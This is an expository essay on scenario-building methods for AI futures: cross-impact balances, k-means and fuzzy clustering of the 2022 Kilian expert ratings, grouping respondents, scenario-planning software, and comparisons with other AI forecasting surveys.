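A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. An expert can use one to give a joint probability in two steps:

1. State the probability of AGI, say 0.51.
2. Assume that AGI arrives and state the probability of a competitive takeoff, say 0.70.

If an expert puts the probability of AGI at 0.51 and the probability of a competitive takeoff given AGI at 0.70, the probability of both is 0.51 × 0.70 = 0.357. Another question can test whether the expert's answers are consistent. If the same expert puts the overall probability of a competitive takeoff at 0.55, the probability of a competitive takeoff without AGI has to be (0.55 − 0.357) / 0.49 = 0.39. An expert who instead answers 0.80 has given inconsistent numbers and should reconsider at least one of them.

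The main drawback of conditional questions is their number. The survey form had 46 conditions with two ratings each, or 92 ratings in total. Adding one conditional question for each of the 981 pairs would take more than eight hours at half a minute per question, and few volunteers would finish.

Even if an expert gave a probability for every pair of conditions, those answers would not determine the probability of a larger combination. Suppose three conditions each have a probability of 0.5, and each pair has a joint probability of 0.25. The probability of all three could be anything from 0 to 0.25. To specify the probability of every configuration, an expert would have to provide almost as many numbers as there are configurations.

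A group can reduce this number by first deciding which dimensions affect one another directly. It can then use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of these influences with conditional probabilities attached. Suppose there are fourteen dimensions with three conditions each, where one dimension depends on no others, one depends on one other, and twelve depend on two others each. The experts then need 2 + 6 + 12 × 18 = 224 probabilities. They must also judge that every other link is indirect, which is a substantial assumption. Ritchey notes that a group planning to turn its model into such a network can skip the consistency check, since an impossible pair would get a probability of zero.

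A study that ends with only a few scenarios can estimate their probabilities with less work. After writing the scenarios, the researchers can take each scenario's conditions in order and ask for the probability of each one given all the earlier ones. Multiplying the answers within a scenario gives its probability. Four scenarios with fourteen conditions each need 56 answers, fewer than the 92 ratings in the original survey.

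The later questions are difficult because an expert has to imagine a world in which up to thirteen specific things have already happened. Small errors also compound. If each of an expert's fourteen answers is 10 percent too high, the final result is almost four times what it should be, since 1.1¹⁴ is about 3.8. The result would be more useful for comparing the four scenarios than as an exact probability for any of them. Groups of experts could share the work by subject.

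### Cross-impact balances

*Cross-impact balance* analysis (CIB) asks experts about influences instead of probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced it in 2006, and Turoff and Bañuls (2011) mention it among recent developments in cross-impact analysis, an older family of methods for studying how events affect one another. According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts estimate how much each state of a system promotes or inhibits every other state, using literature, experts or their own experience. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where the method originated, recommends such methods for problems that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work out in their heads.

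A CCA records only whether two conditions can coexist. CIB also records how each condition affects the other, so the effect of an arms race on governance is scored separately from the effect of governance on an arms race. The scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

A small example has three dimensions: race dynamics (cooperation or arms race), international governance (weak or strong) and transition (slow or fast). None of the eight configurations is plainly contradictory, so a CCA might keep them all. Each row shows how a condition affects the conditions in the columns. The scores are only illustrative.

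| | Cooperation | Arms race | Weak | Strong | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | | | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Arms race | | | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Weak governance | −1 | +1 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Strong governance | +2 | −2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Slow transition | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Fast transition | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | | |

A slow transition slightly promotes weak governance in this table, on the theory that governments see no hurry to act.

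To test a configuration, the analyst adds up the scores that each condition receives from the chosen conditions in the other dimensions. A configuration is consistent if, in every dimension, the chosen condition has the highest total or ties for it. In symbols, the total for condition *l* in dimension *j* is

θ(*j*, *l*) = Σ C(*zᵢ* → *l*), summed over every dimension *i* other than *j*

where *zᵢ* is the chosen condition in dimension *i* and C is the score in the table.

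Take cooperation, weak governance and a slow transition:

- Race dynamics: cooperation gets −1 from weak governance and +1 from the slow transition, for a total of 0. An arms race gets +1 and −1, also 0. The tie allows cooperation to stay.
- Governance: weak gets −2 from cooperation and +1 from the slow transition, for a total of −1. Strong gets +2 and −1, for a total of +1. The chosen condition loses.
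- Transition: slow gets +1 from cooperation and 0 from weak governance, for a total of +1. Fast gets −1. Slow stays.

The configuration fails the consistency check because cooperation would push governance from weak to strong. The analyst then tests cooperation with strong governance and a slow transition, and this configuration passes in all three dimensions. Of the eight configurations, only this one and its opposite, an arms race with weak governance and a fast transition, are consistent.

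Changing one judgement can change the result. If a slow transition promotes weak governance by 2 instead of 1, and hinders strong governance by 2, weak and strong governance tie in the failed configuration, which then passes and brings the number of consistent configurations to three. If the effect is 3, weak governance scores higher, and the future with cooperation and strong governance is no longer consistent. Two experts who agree on almost every judgement could therefore produce different lists of scenarios.

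The parts of a consistent configuration support one another, but that doesn't make the configuration probable. The example gives no reason to think cooperation is more likely than an arms race. A configuration that fails the consistency check may also occur for a while, since governments can cooperate for years before they build strong institutions. Such a temporary state could matter more for planning over a decade than the stable one that follows it.

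Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, teaches the method with a fictional country called Somewhereland, which has 486 possible configurations. He says the method's limitations include the time it takes and the limited number of dimensions it can handle. He also notes that CIB studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. As in morphological analysis, the conditions within each dimension should be complete and mutually exclusive, so the overlaps in the AI survey would be a problem here too.

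The published AI ratings can't fill a CIB matrix, because respondents never judged how one condition affects another. A full matrix for the 46 conditions would need two scores for each of the 981 pairs, or 1,962 in total. A small group could divide these by subject, with specialists in international relations scoring the links between governance and race dynamics, for example. Links that clearly have no effect can stay at zero. This would take far more work than the survey, but it would provide information about combinations that the original questions couldn't, even with more respondents.

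### A matrix from simulated experts

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do this work. Their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, applies CIB to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The same model played all five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to criticise one another and not to agree too quickly, but required the panel to reach one answer on each item.

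The panel chose 15 dimensions with three conditions each, which gives 14.3 million configurations, close to the size of the AI matrix. Filling in every influence takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. The panel also gave each score a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

To address the sensitivity to single judgements, the researchers used these confidence levels to run the analysis 10,000 times, each time drawing the scores at random around the panel's answers. The standard deviation was 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest, and it grew for later periods. If the draws were normally distributed, a score of +1 would come out at +2 or more about a quarter of the time at the lowest confidence and almost never at the highest. The researchers also added random shocks to the matrix and to the totals to see which scenarios remained consistent.

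The setup could handle some relationships that a basic CIB matrix leaves out. The panel could forbid pairs outright, as in a CCA. The panel also added a rule for a three-way effect, in which fast permitting helps the electricity grid more when public acceptance is high.

The output includes the share of runs in which each condition holds at each date. By 2050, the runs shift toward emissions in line with net zero. The shares depend on the panel's scores, the starting conditions and the size of the random changes, even though they look like probabilities. If the panel overestimated how much climate policy reduces emissions, most of the 10,000 runs would contain the same mistake.

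Ross and Ross warn that a consistent scenario can still make a poor story, because conditions that fit the scores may be hard to justify together. They kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that readers can trace each decision. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect than in most workshops, although few people will read that much. The confidence levels are harder to check, since they came from the same model as the scores and the paper doesn't compare either with human experts' answers.

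The researchers allow people to step in at any stage, but in this application the panels worked without human involvement. When Haqq-Misra and colleagues had people review every pair, they found errors in the model's assessments, even though they had asked it only whether conditions were compatible. Scoring the direction and strength of an influence is harder, so a matrix like this one would be safer as a first draft for human experts to correct.

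## Clustering the combinations into scenario classes

Kilian and colleagues combined the conditions into 1,120 pairs, each with an average impact score and an average likelihood score. Each pair is a point on a chart with those two scores as its axes. The researchers grouped the points with k-means, an algorithm that requires the number of groups, *k*, to be set in advance.

### How k-means works

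The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose *k* starting points as the first centres, usually at random.
2. Put every point in the group of the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

The aim is to have every point as close as possible to the average of its group. In symbols, k-means tries to minimise

*J* = Σ [(*x* − *x̄*)² + (*y* − *ȳ*)²]

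where *x* and *y* are the impact and likelihood of a pair, *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages for the pair's group, and the sum covers all pairs.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase *J*, so the algorithm always stops. But it can stop at a worse grouping than another starting point would have given, so analysts run it several times and keep the grouping with the lowest *J*. Scikit-learn, the software library that Kilian and colleagues used, ran k-means from ten starts by default in 2022, so one unlucky start probably didn't determine their groups.

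Extra runs of k-means don't help if one axis dominates the distances between points. In the published ratings, impact runs from 0.20 to 0.88 and likelihood only from 0.33 to 0.66, so k-means will mostly divide the points by impact. An analyst can prevent this by rescaling both axes to the same spread. Whether that improves the clusters depends on whether a difference of 0.1 matters equally on both axes, which the survey doesn't establish. Kilian and colleagues don't mention rescaling.

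K-means returns *k* groups whether or not the data contain distinct groups. If the points form one even cloud and the analyst asks for four groups, the algorithm will split the cloud into four.

### Twelve pairs from the published ratings

Pairing each of the four transition conditions with each of the three diffusion conditions gives twelve combinations. Each combination is plotted as a point by averaging the published ratings of its two conditions, with impact as the first coordinate and likelihood as the second. "Competitive" refers to the moderate controlled transition, and "uncontrolled" refers to the other moderate transition.

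| | Decentralised | Multipolar | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.30, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.495 | 0.475, 0.355 |
| Competitive | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.605 | 0.625, 0.465 |
| Uncontrolled | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.58, 0.605 | 0.675, 0.465 |
| Fast | 0.64, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.555 | 0.815, 0.415 |

Suppose the analyst asks for two groups and starts from opposite corners of the table, slow-decentralised and fast-centralised. Six pairs are closer to slow-decentralised: the three slow ones, competitive-decentralised, competitive-multipolar and uncontrolled-decentralised. The other six are closer to fast-centralised. The averages of the two groups are about (0.44, 0.48) and (0.68, 0.50). When the algorithm measures the distances again from these averages, no pair changes group, so it stops after one round.

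The groups differ by 0.24 in impact and by only 0.01 in likelihood. Impact accounts for nearly 80 percent of the squared variation among the twelve points, so k-means in effect sorted the pairs into less and more dangerous ones.

The lower group contains both slow-centralised and competitive-multipolar. In a slow-centralised future, one laboratory or government programme develops powerful AI over several decades. In a competitive-multipolar future, companies in several countries develop it within ten years, with their governments urging them on. A treaty between the leading developers would be central to the competitive-multipolar future but almost irrelevant to the slow-centralised one. The two pairs are in the same group because their average impacts are similar, but no single story could cover both.

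Pairs with almost identical scores can describe very different events. The two closest points in the table, competitive-centralised and fast-decentralised, are less than 0.02 apart. The first is a race lasting years that ends with a single developer holding the technology, while the second is a jump to superintelligence within days, using a system that anyone can download. Any *k* small enough to produce a manageable number of scenarios will probably put them in the same cluster.

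Averaging causes part of this problem before the clustering begins, because it pulls the scores of unusual combinations toward the middle. Fast takeoff has an impact of 0.88, but pairing it with decentralised diffusion reduces the score to 0.64, below the 0.675 for an uncontrolled transition with centralised diffusion. Some experts might consider a fast takeoff worse if the AI is widely available than if one laboratory holds it. Averaging can't capture that opinion, because an average is never higher than the larger of the two ratings. The impacts of the four transition conditions have a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.14 for the twelve pairs.

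Different starting points can change the result. If the algorithm starts from slow-decentralised and fast-multipolar, the first round puts four pairs in the lower group and eight in the upper. The second round moves uncontrolled-decentralised to the lower group, and the algorithm stops with five pairs in the lower group and seven in the upper. The total squared distance is 0.1356, less than one percent worse than the 0.1346 for the six-six split. Only competitive-multipolar, which combines the most likely form of diffusion with one of the two most likely transitions, is in a different group in the two results.

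Rescaling changes the result more. With the original scores, separating the three slow pairs from the other nine gives a total of 0.164, clearly worse than the six-six split. If the analyst rescales both axes to a standard deviation of 1, the total is 14.4 for slow against the rest and 15.5 for the six-six split. The better grouping then puts all the slow futures together, which makes a more natural scenario, although the experts' answers are the same.

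### Choosing the number of groups

Minimizing *J* can't determine how many groups to use, because the lowest possible *J* never rises as *k* increases. For the twelve pairs it is 0.303 with one group, 0.135 for the six-six split, about 0.075 with three groups and zero when every pair has its own group. Analysts often look for the point where the improvement levels off, but people can disagree about where that is.

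The *silhouette* measures how well a point fits its group. Let *a* be the point's average distance to the others in its own group, and *b* its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The silhouette runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a value around 0 means it lies on the border between groups. For competitive-multipolar in the six-six split, *a* is 0.190 and *b* is 0.189, so its silhouette is about −0.01. The algorithm put its nearest neighbour, uncontrolled-multipolar, in the other group, although the two are only 0.05 apart.

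To compare values of *k*, the analyst averages the silhouettes of all the points and prefers the *k* with the highest average. Here, the average for two groups is 0.40. With three groups, k-means can put the slow pairs in one group, the moderate pairs with decentralised or multipolar diffusion in another, and the fast and moderate-centralised pairs in the third. The average is again 0.40, so the silhouette gives no reason to prefer three groups, although they are easier to turn into stories.

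The analyst can also test whether the groups are stable by drawing a new sample from the original respondents, allowing repeats, then recalculating the averages and clustering again. After a few hundred rounds, the analyst can count how often any two pairs end up in the same group. In the example, raising the impact of a competitive takeoff from 0.50 to 0.56 moves competitive-multipolar into the upper group. The standard error of an average from 42 respondents is about 0.04, so a different sample could easily have produced that change.

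Kilian and colleagues report neither check. They describe the number of clusters as "user-defined" and suggest four to ten for many tight groups, or two to four for a few large ones that leave room for detailed scenarios. They chose four, the same number of scenarios that the simpler two-axis method always produces. They also tried another algorithm and call k-means the "best fit", but give no figures for the comparison. The other algorithm was probably hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest points step by step, since the article they cite in support of k-means compares those two.

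The large number of pairs makes the groups look better supported than they are. All 1,120 pairs come from the ratings of fewer than fifty conditions, so a small error in the rating for fast takeoff shifts more than forty pairs at once. A stability check should therefore resample respondents rather than pairs, because resampling pairs would treat each one as separate evidence.

### From groups of pairs to four scenarios

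K-means puts each pair in one group, but a scenario needs a list of conditions, and each condition belongs to dozens of pairs that may end up in different groups. The six-six split shows the difficulty on a small scale:

| Condition | Pairs in the lower-impact group | Pairs in the higher-impact group |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Competitive | 2 | 1 |
| Uncontrolled | 1 | 2 |
| Fast | 0 | 3 |
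| Decentralised | 3 | 1 |
| Multipolar | 2 | 2 |
| Centralised | 1 | 3 |

An analyst could put each condition in the group that contains most of its pairs. This rule clearly places "slow" and "fast" but leaves multipolar diffusion tied. It would also put two transitions, slow and competitive, in the lower group, although a scenario can have only one.

Kilian and colleagues write that they evaluated the clusters "to align the highest score for each condition to one of the four groupings". It is unclear whether the highest score means impact, likelihood or a combination. A rule that uses each condition once could not have produced the scenarios, because ten of the fourteen dimensions have only three conditions. Four complete scenarios must repeat at least one condition in each of those dimensions, and somebody had to decide which. In the published scenarios, HLMI in 20 to 40 years, corporate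 monopolies and multipolar diffusion each appear twice, and development in the West appears three times.

These are the four scenarios in outline:

| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | Slow | Moderate | Unexpected and widely distributed | Fast |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | Multipolar | Distributed, with multipolar elements | Centralised |
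| Politics | Countries turn inward | Corporate monopolies | Corporate monopolies | Arms race |
| Region | United States or Europe | The West | The West | East or South Asia |
| Trigger | A new approach to AI | A simulated or real body | A new insight into intelligence | Compute overhang |
| Main risk | Misuse, especially cyber-attacks | Structural change in society | Misaligned goals | Failures, inner misalignment, power-seeking |
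| HLMI arrives in | Over 40 years | 20 to 40 years | 20 to 40 years | Under 20 years |

The stories include many details that respondents never rated. Balancing Act starts with a retreat from globalisation after the COVID-19 pandemic. The large technology companies lose their lead, and online communities look for new approaches to AI, possibly with quantum computing. In Accelerating Change, power passes from nation states to corporations. In Emergence, governments treat AI as a strategic asset, and some companies work with the military or come under state ownership.

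In the Shadow Intelligent Networks scenario, many AI systems become generally capable by communicating with one another. The experts rated the "ecology" condition at 0.66 for likelihood, the highest score under "Capability", which gave Kilian and colleagues a reason to include a scenario like this. But they modelled the plot closely on a 2019 proposal by Eric Drexler, who described advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services rather than a single agent. They call the scenario low-capability, although their definition of an AI ecology includes systems that reach human and superhuman levels in several domains.

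Kilian and colleagues describe the transition in Accelerating Change as uncontrolled in their summary but as competitive in the full description. The two conditions have the same likelihood, 0.55, and their impacts differ by only 0.10, so the scores don't help much in choosing between them. The scenario also combines good safety standards and governance with a tense world. Kilian and colleagues note that some of its conditions correlate negatively with its main ones, and they value the unusual combination that results. Keeping the scenario for that reason is reasonable, because planners have probably thought less about such a future, but it is the opposite of grouping conditions whose ratings rise together.

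Kilian and colleagues assess Emergence as less likely than the other three scenarios. The published ratings cover its speed, diffusion and timeline:

| Scenario | Conditions | Average impact | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow, decentralised, over 40 years | 0.31 | 0.417 |
| Accelerating Change (competitive version) | Competitive, multipolar, 20 to 40 years | 0.55 | 0.623 |
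| Emergence | Fast, centralised, under 20 years | 0.80 | 0.417 |

On these three dimensions, Emergence and Balancing Act have the same average likelihood. The other eleven dimensions could still put Emergence last, but it isn't obvious that they do, because one of its other conditions, power-seeking, has a likelihood of 0.65. The two scenarios differ much more in impact. Kilian and colleagues say that the four scenarios run from the lowest impact to the highest, though a caption describes the third, Shadow Intelligent Networks, as low-impact.

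The survey and clustering make the four scenarios seem more authoritative than they are, because another team could have written quite different ones from the same 1,120 pairs and four clusters. Writing scenarios always requires judgement, and its use here is not a flaw.

### Letting conditions belong to several groups

Multipolar diffusion fits both groups in the example equally well, but k-means cannot record that. *Fuzzy clustering* gives each item a degree of membership in every group. In its most common form, the degrees depend on the squared distances to the centres. With the centres of the six-six split, competitive-multipolar would belong 59 percent to the lower group and 41 percent to the upper, while fast-centralised would belong 85 percent to the upper. These percentages describe how well a point fits a group and are not probabilities.

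*A network-based fuzzy clustering approach to classify Delphi outputs in scenario development* (Calleo, Di Zio and Bolzan, 2025) applies fuzzy clustering to a network. Each answer from a Delphi survey is a point, and correlations between the experts' responses determine the links. An answer can belong to several clusters to different degrees. Measures of centrality show which answers connect the rest and might deserve more attention in the scenarios. The researchers test the method on the future of families in northeast Italy.

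*Classification of Delphi outputs through robust ranking and fuzzy clustering* (Di Zio, 2021), an earlier version, also covers that region. It clusters ranks and reports uncertainty intervals that analysts can use to monitor the quality of the experts' projections. Such intervals would have shown the weak position of competitive-multipolar.

Fuzzy membership would suit the AI conditions because many of them overlap. An analyst could see that HLMI in 20 to 40 years belongs to two scenarios and use it in both without making an unexplained exception. But the analyst would still have to choose the number of groups and decide how much membership a condition needs to be included in a scenario. If the input is pair averages, fuzzy clustering will still place slow-centralised and competitive-multipolar mostly in the same group.

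Clustering the experts' correlations avoids pair averages but requires many respondents. *Community detection in small-sample ordinal regimes* (Calleo, Di Zio and Maturo, 2026) states that standard methods for finding a few themes in many questions typically need five or ten respondents per question. With fewer, the correlations are so noisy that the themes often don't reappear in another sample. Delphi surveys usually ask 20 to 100 questions and rarely have more than 40 or 50 experts. The AI survey has the same shortage, with about 1.7 respondents per condition for likelihood and 0.9 for impact.

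Calleo and colleagues also complain that researchers often borrow a clustering algorithm from another field without testing whether it suits such data. They compare several algorithms on artificial data whose true groups they know. In their networks, they keep a link only if the correlation passes a statistical test, whereas the AI study kept every correlation above 0.6.

For one family of algorithms, analysts choose the number of groups with the *eigengap*. They calculate a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from a matrix that describes the network, and look for the largest jump between consecutive values. Small eigenvalues indicate that the network nearly splits into separate pieces. If the first five are 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.55 and 0.61, the largest jump comes after the third, which suggests three groups. This method makes the number of groups less arbitrary, but it works poorly when no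 jump is much larger than the others.

Calleo and colleagues interpret the groups as "belief systems" shared by the panel, and they expect these to form coherent building blocks for scenarios. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because the two communities in the AI study also looked more like lists of worries and reassurances than possible futures.

### Grouping the experts instead

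If ratings mainly show how people think, it makes sense to group the people. Suppose half the experts rate fast takeoff at 0.80 and centralised diffusion at 0.70, and the other half rate them at 0.10 and 0.06. The averages would match the published 0.45 and 0.38, but the first group would see a fast takeoff under one developer as the leading scenario, while the second would find it very implausible.

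One view in the LessWrong discussion *scenario planning for ai x risk* is that four scenarios drawn from expert forecasts can be no better as predictions than the forecasts themselves. The reply is that clusters may predict better than the forecasts do directly, because experts disagree. For pair averages, the first view seems right, since averaging has already removed the disagreement. The reply is stronger if each cluster is a group of people with a consistent picture of the future, because one of those pictures may turn out to be roughly correct.

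Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such groups among 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9 percent worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews.

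Field found two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can simply turn off a system that behaves badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People with the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

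He inferred these outlooks from correlations between statements and didn't run a clustering algorithm on the respondents. His network connects two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. He also included only the statements with the strongest correlations, so the pattern looks cleaner than it would with the full set of answers.

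Experts' beliefs can be correlated without the experts forming two camps. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a line from unworried to very worried. Field's percentages suggest a lot of overlap. In his table, 43 percent agree with the "tool" statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77 percent agree with the "agent" statement that technical researchers should consider those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent of them agreed with both statements.

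Professions differ more clearly. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came through the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The response rate was about 10 percent, and Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

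Kilian and colleagues could group their respondents if they have the individual answers. Each person who rated all 46 conditions for likelihood is a point with 46 coordinates, and k-means can cluster these points the same way it clusters points in two dimensions. The analyst should first subtract each person's average rating from their answers, or the groups will mostly separate people who give high ratings from people who give low ones. The average ratings within each group then show which transition, timeline and developer its members consider most likely, and a writer can use those as the starting point for a scenario.

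Grouping the respondents would keep more of the experts' reasoning than pairing averages does, because the same people supplied every rating in a group. But dividing 79 respondents into four groups would leave about 20 in each, which would raise the standard error of an average to about 0.056. Every question was optional, so some people would have gaps in their answers. The researchers would still need to ask which conditions would happen together.

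### Choosing scenarios because they differ

Clustering combines similar futures. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes software that instead looks for futures that are as different as possible, treating scenario writing as a planning problem. The analyst describes the present situation, the events that can follow, what each actor wants and a few *drivers*, which are the factors whose final values distinguish one scenario from another. The software then searches for chains of events up to a maximum length and returns one scenario for each distinct outcome it can reach.

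Abdelwahed and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of Shell's planning before the 1973 oil crisis. The two drivers are whether the oil-producing countries act together and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, which gives four possible outcomes. In one chain of events, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the producers respond with an embargo. Under one rule, an embargo requires united producers, so the software rejects any chain in which the producers split while the embargo continues.

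Each scenario must also pass several tests. An actor's move must serve its own aims, respond to a move against it or prepare for such a move. Something the organisation cares about must change, such as an importer's ability to buy oil. The outcome must also differ from what the organisation already expects, which rules out the future in which producers are united and there is peace.

The software doesn't rank scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones. The researchers contrast this with an earlier IBM system, which scores chains of events by estimated likelihood and then clusters them into scenarios. They also note that morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce a final state without the events that lead to it. The AI study has the same gap, since its matrix can contain "fast" and "arms race" but not the events that lead to them, which the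 writer has to invent.

In their main test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled relations among six countries as of January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. Limited to five events, the software returned eight scenarios that put five of the 15 pairs at war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each appeared at the end of a scenario. If each war involved one pair, five pairs chosen at random would have included all three only about 2 percent of the time. But anyone choosing in 2021 would have started with countries that were already hostile, and the researchers presumably wrote the rules knowing what had happened since. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of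 January 2024.

For AI, the analyst would have to write rules for events that nobody has seen, such as what has to happen before a system can improve itself within days. Experts disagree about this, and readers may find their disagreement harder to notice in the rules than in a table of ratings. The number of drivers also has to stay small. If all fourteen dimensions were drivers, there would be 15 million possible outcomes, too many for one scenario each to be useful.

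With only transition and diffusion as drivers, there are twelve possible outcomes. A planner who wants four could choose slow-decentralised, competitive-multipolar, uncontrolled-decentralised and fast-centralised, which together include all seven conditions. This set is close to the four scenarios that Kilian and colleagues published, and the planner can choose it without ratings or k-means. The ratings are useful for dividing a budget among the four, since variety alone gives no reason to spend more on one than another.

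## How the ratings compare with probability surveys and with events since 2022

Respondents to the 2022 survey could rate every condition in a dimension as likely. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, so respondents could not rate every outcome as likely. On average, the 170 respondents gave 24 percent to an extremely good outcome, 28 to a good one, 17 to a neutral one, 13 to a bad one and 18 to an existential catastrophe.

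These numbers can be added like probabilities. The last two show that the group put 31 percent on a bad result, whereas two of the 2022 ratings can add up to more than 100 percent. But nobody can check the numbers against events, because Müller and Bostrom set no date and no test for "on balance good".

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asks experts when AI milestones will happen. Some respondents give the year by which they think a milestone has a given probability of happening, and others give the probability that it will happen by a given year. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* dates from the same year as the Kilian ratings. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for a larger version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which appeared in a journal in October 2025.

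Grace and colleagues also used worded scales to ask how likely AI systems in 2043 are to have certain traits and how much concern various scenarios deserve. More than half of respondents thought that six of the scenarios, including the spread of false information, deserve substantial or extreme concern. Someone may be concerned because a scenario is likely or because it would be terrible, and readers can't tell which from a single answer. Kilian and colleagues avoided this by asking about likelihood and impact separately.

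The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, LEAP, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). One question presents slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant without transformative impact. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists estimate what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

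The average expert expected 28 percent of panelists to choose slow and 23 percent to choose rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. The institute's post *Introducing LEAP* first presented these figures as the chances of each scenario, but the revised wording, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, presents them as shares of panelists. The two differ because an expert may be certain that moderate progress will be the most common choice and still expect a fifth of the panel to choose rapid.

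The panel's vote makes a vague scenario testable, and the "best matching" rule assigns outcomes that fall between scenarios to one of them. One critic argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that even the slow scenario includes contested claims, for example about household robots. If there were less progress than the slow scenario describes, "slow" would still match best, but the result would not show how much less progress there had been.

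*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from MIT and the University of Queensland. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. They did this under two scenarios, "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in losses. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent.

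This format combines likelihood and impact. An expert who thinks a risk will probably do little damage but might do enormous damage can put 80 points on "minor" and 20 on "catastrophic", whereas the 2022 impact scale allowed only one choice.

| Survey | What people rated | Answer | Must add up to 100%? | Sample | Asked | Can events score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Long-run effects of HLMI | Percentages for five outcomes | Yes | 170 of 549 invited | 2012–2013 | No |
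| Kilian and colleagues | 46 conditions | Worded scales for likelihood and impact | No | 79 for likelihood, 42 for impact | 2022 | A few conditions |
| AI Impacts, milestones | Dates of AI achievements | Years or probabilities | No | 738, then 2,778 | 2022, 2023 | Yes, if the milestone is clear |
| AI Impacts, traits and concerns | Traits of future AI, worrying scenarios | Worded scales | No | Drawn from the 2,778 | 2023 | Some traits, not concern |
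| Murphy and colleagues | Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Expected shares of the panel | Yes | Standing panel | 2025 | Yes, by a vote |
| Saeri and colleagues | Harm from 24 risks under two policies | 100 points over five levels | Yes, for each risk and policy | 272 experts, 34 to 163 per risk | September–November 2025 | Partly |

The risk study's forecasts can be tested for only one of its two policies, because the world can't follow both. Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different measures. The scale also has a gap between "severe", which ends at 10 billion dollars, and "catastrophic", so a loss of 50 billion dollars fits neither category.

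Answers can't simply be combined across risks to get an overall probability, even if they add up to 100 within each risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts expected an 85 percent chance, because catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts about the combined probability.

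### When HLMI arrives

In the 2022 ratings, HLMI in 20 to 40 years was rated highest, at 0.66. HLMI in under 20 years was rated lowest, at 0.42, practically tied with HLMI in over 40 years. It somewhat surprised Kilian and colleagues that 20 to 40 years ranked first, because most earlier surveys had pointed to 40 years or more.

AI researchers who answered other surveys around that time agreed with the order of the ratings. The combined forecast from AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about 2059. In the 2023 survey, the date for the same chance was 2047. Both dates fall in the middle band, which runs from about 2042 to 2062 in the published scenarios.

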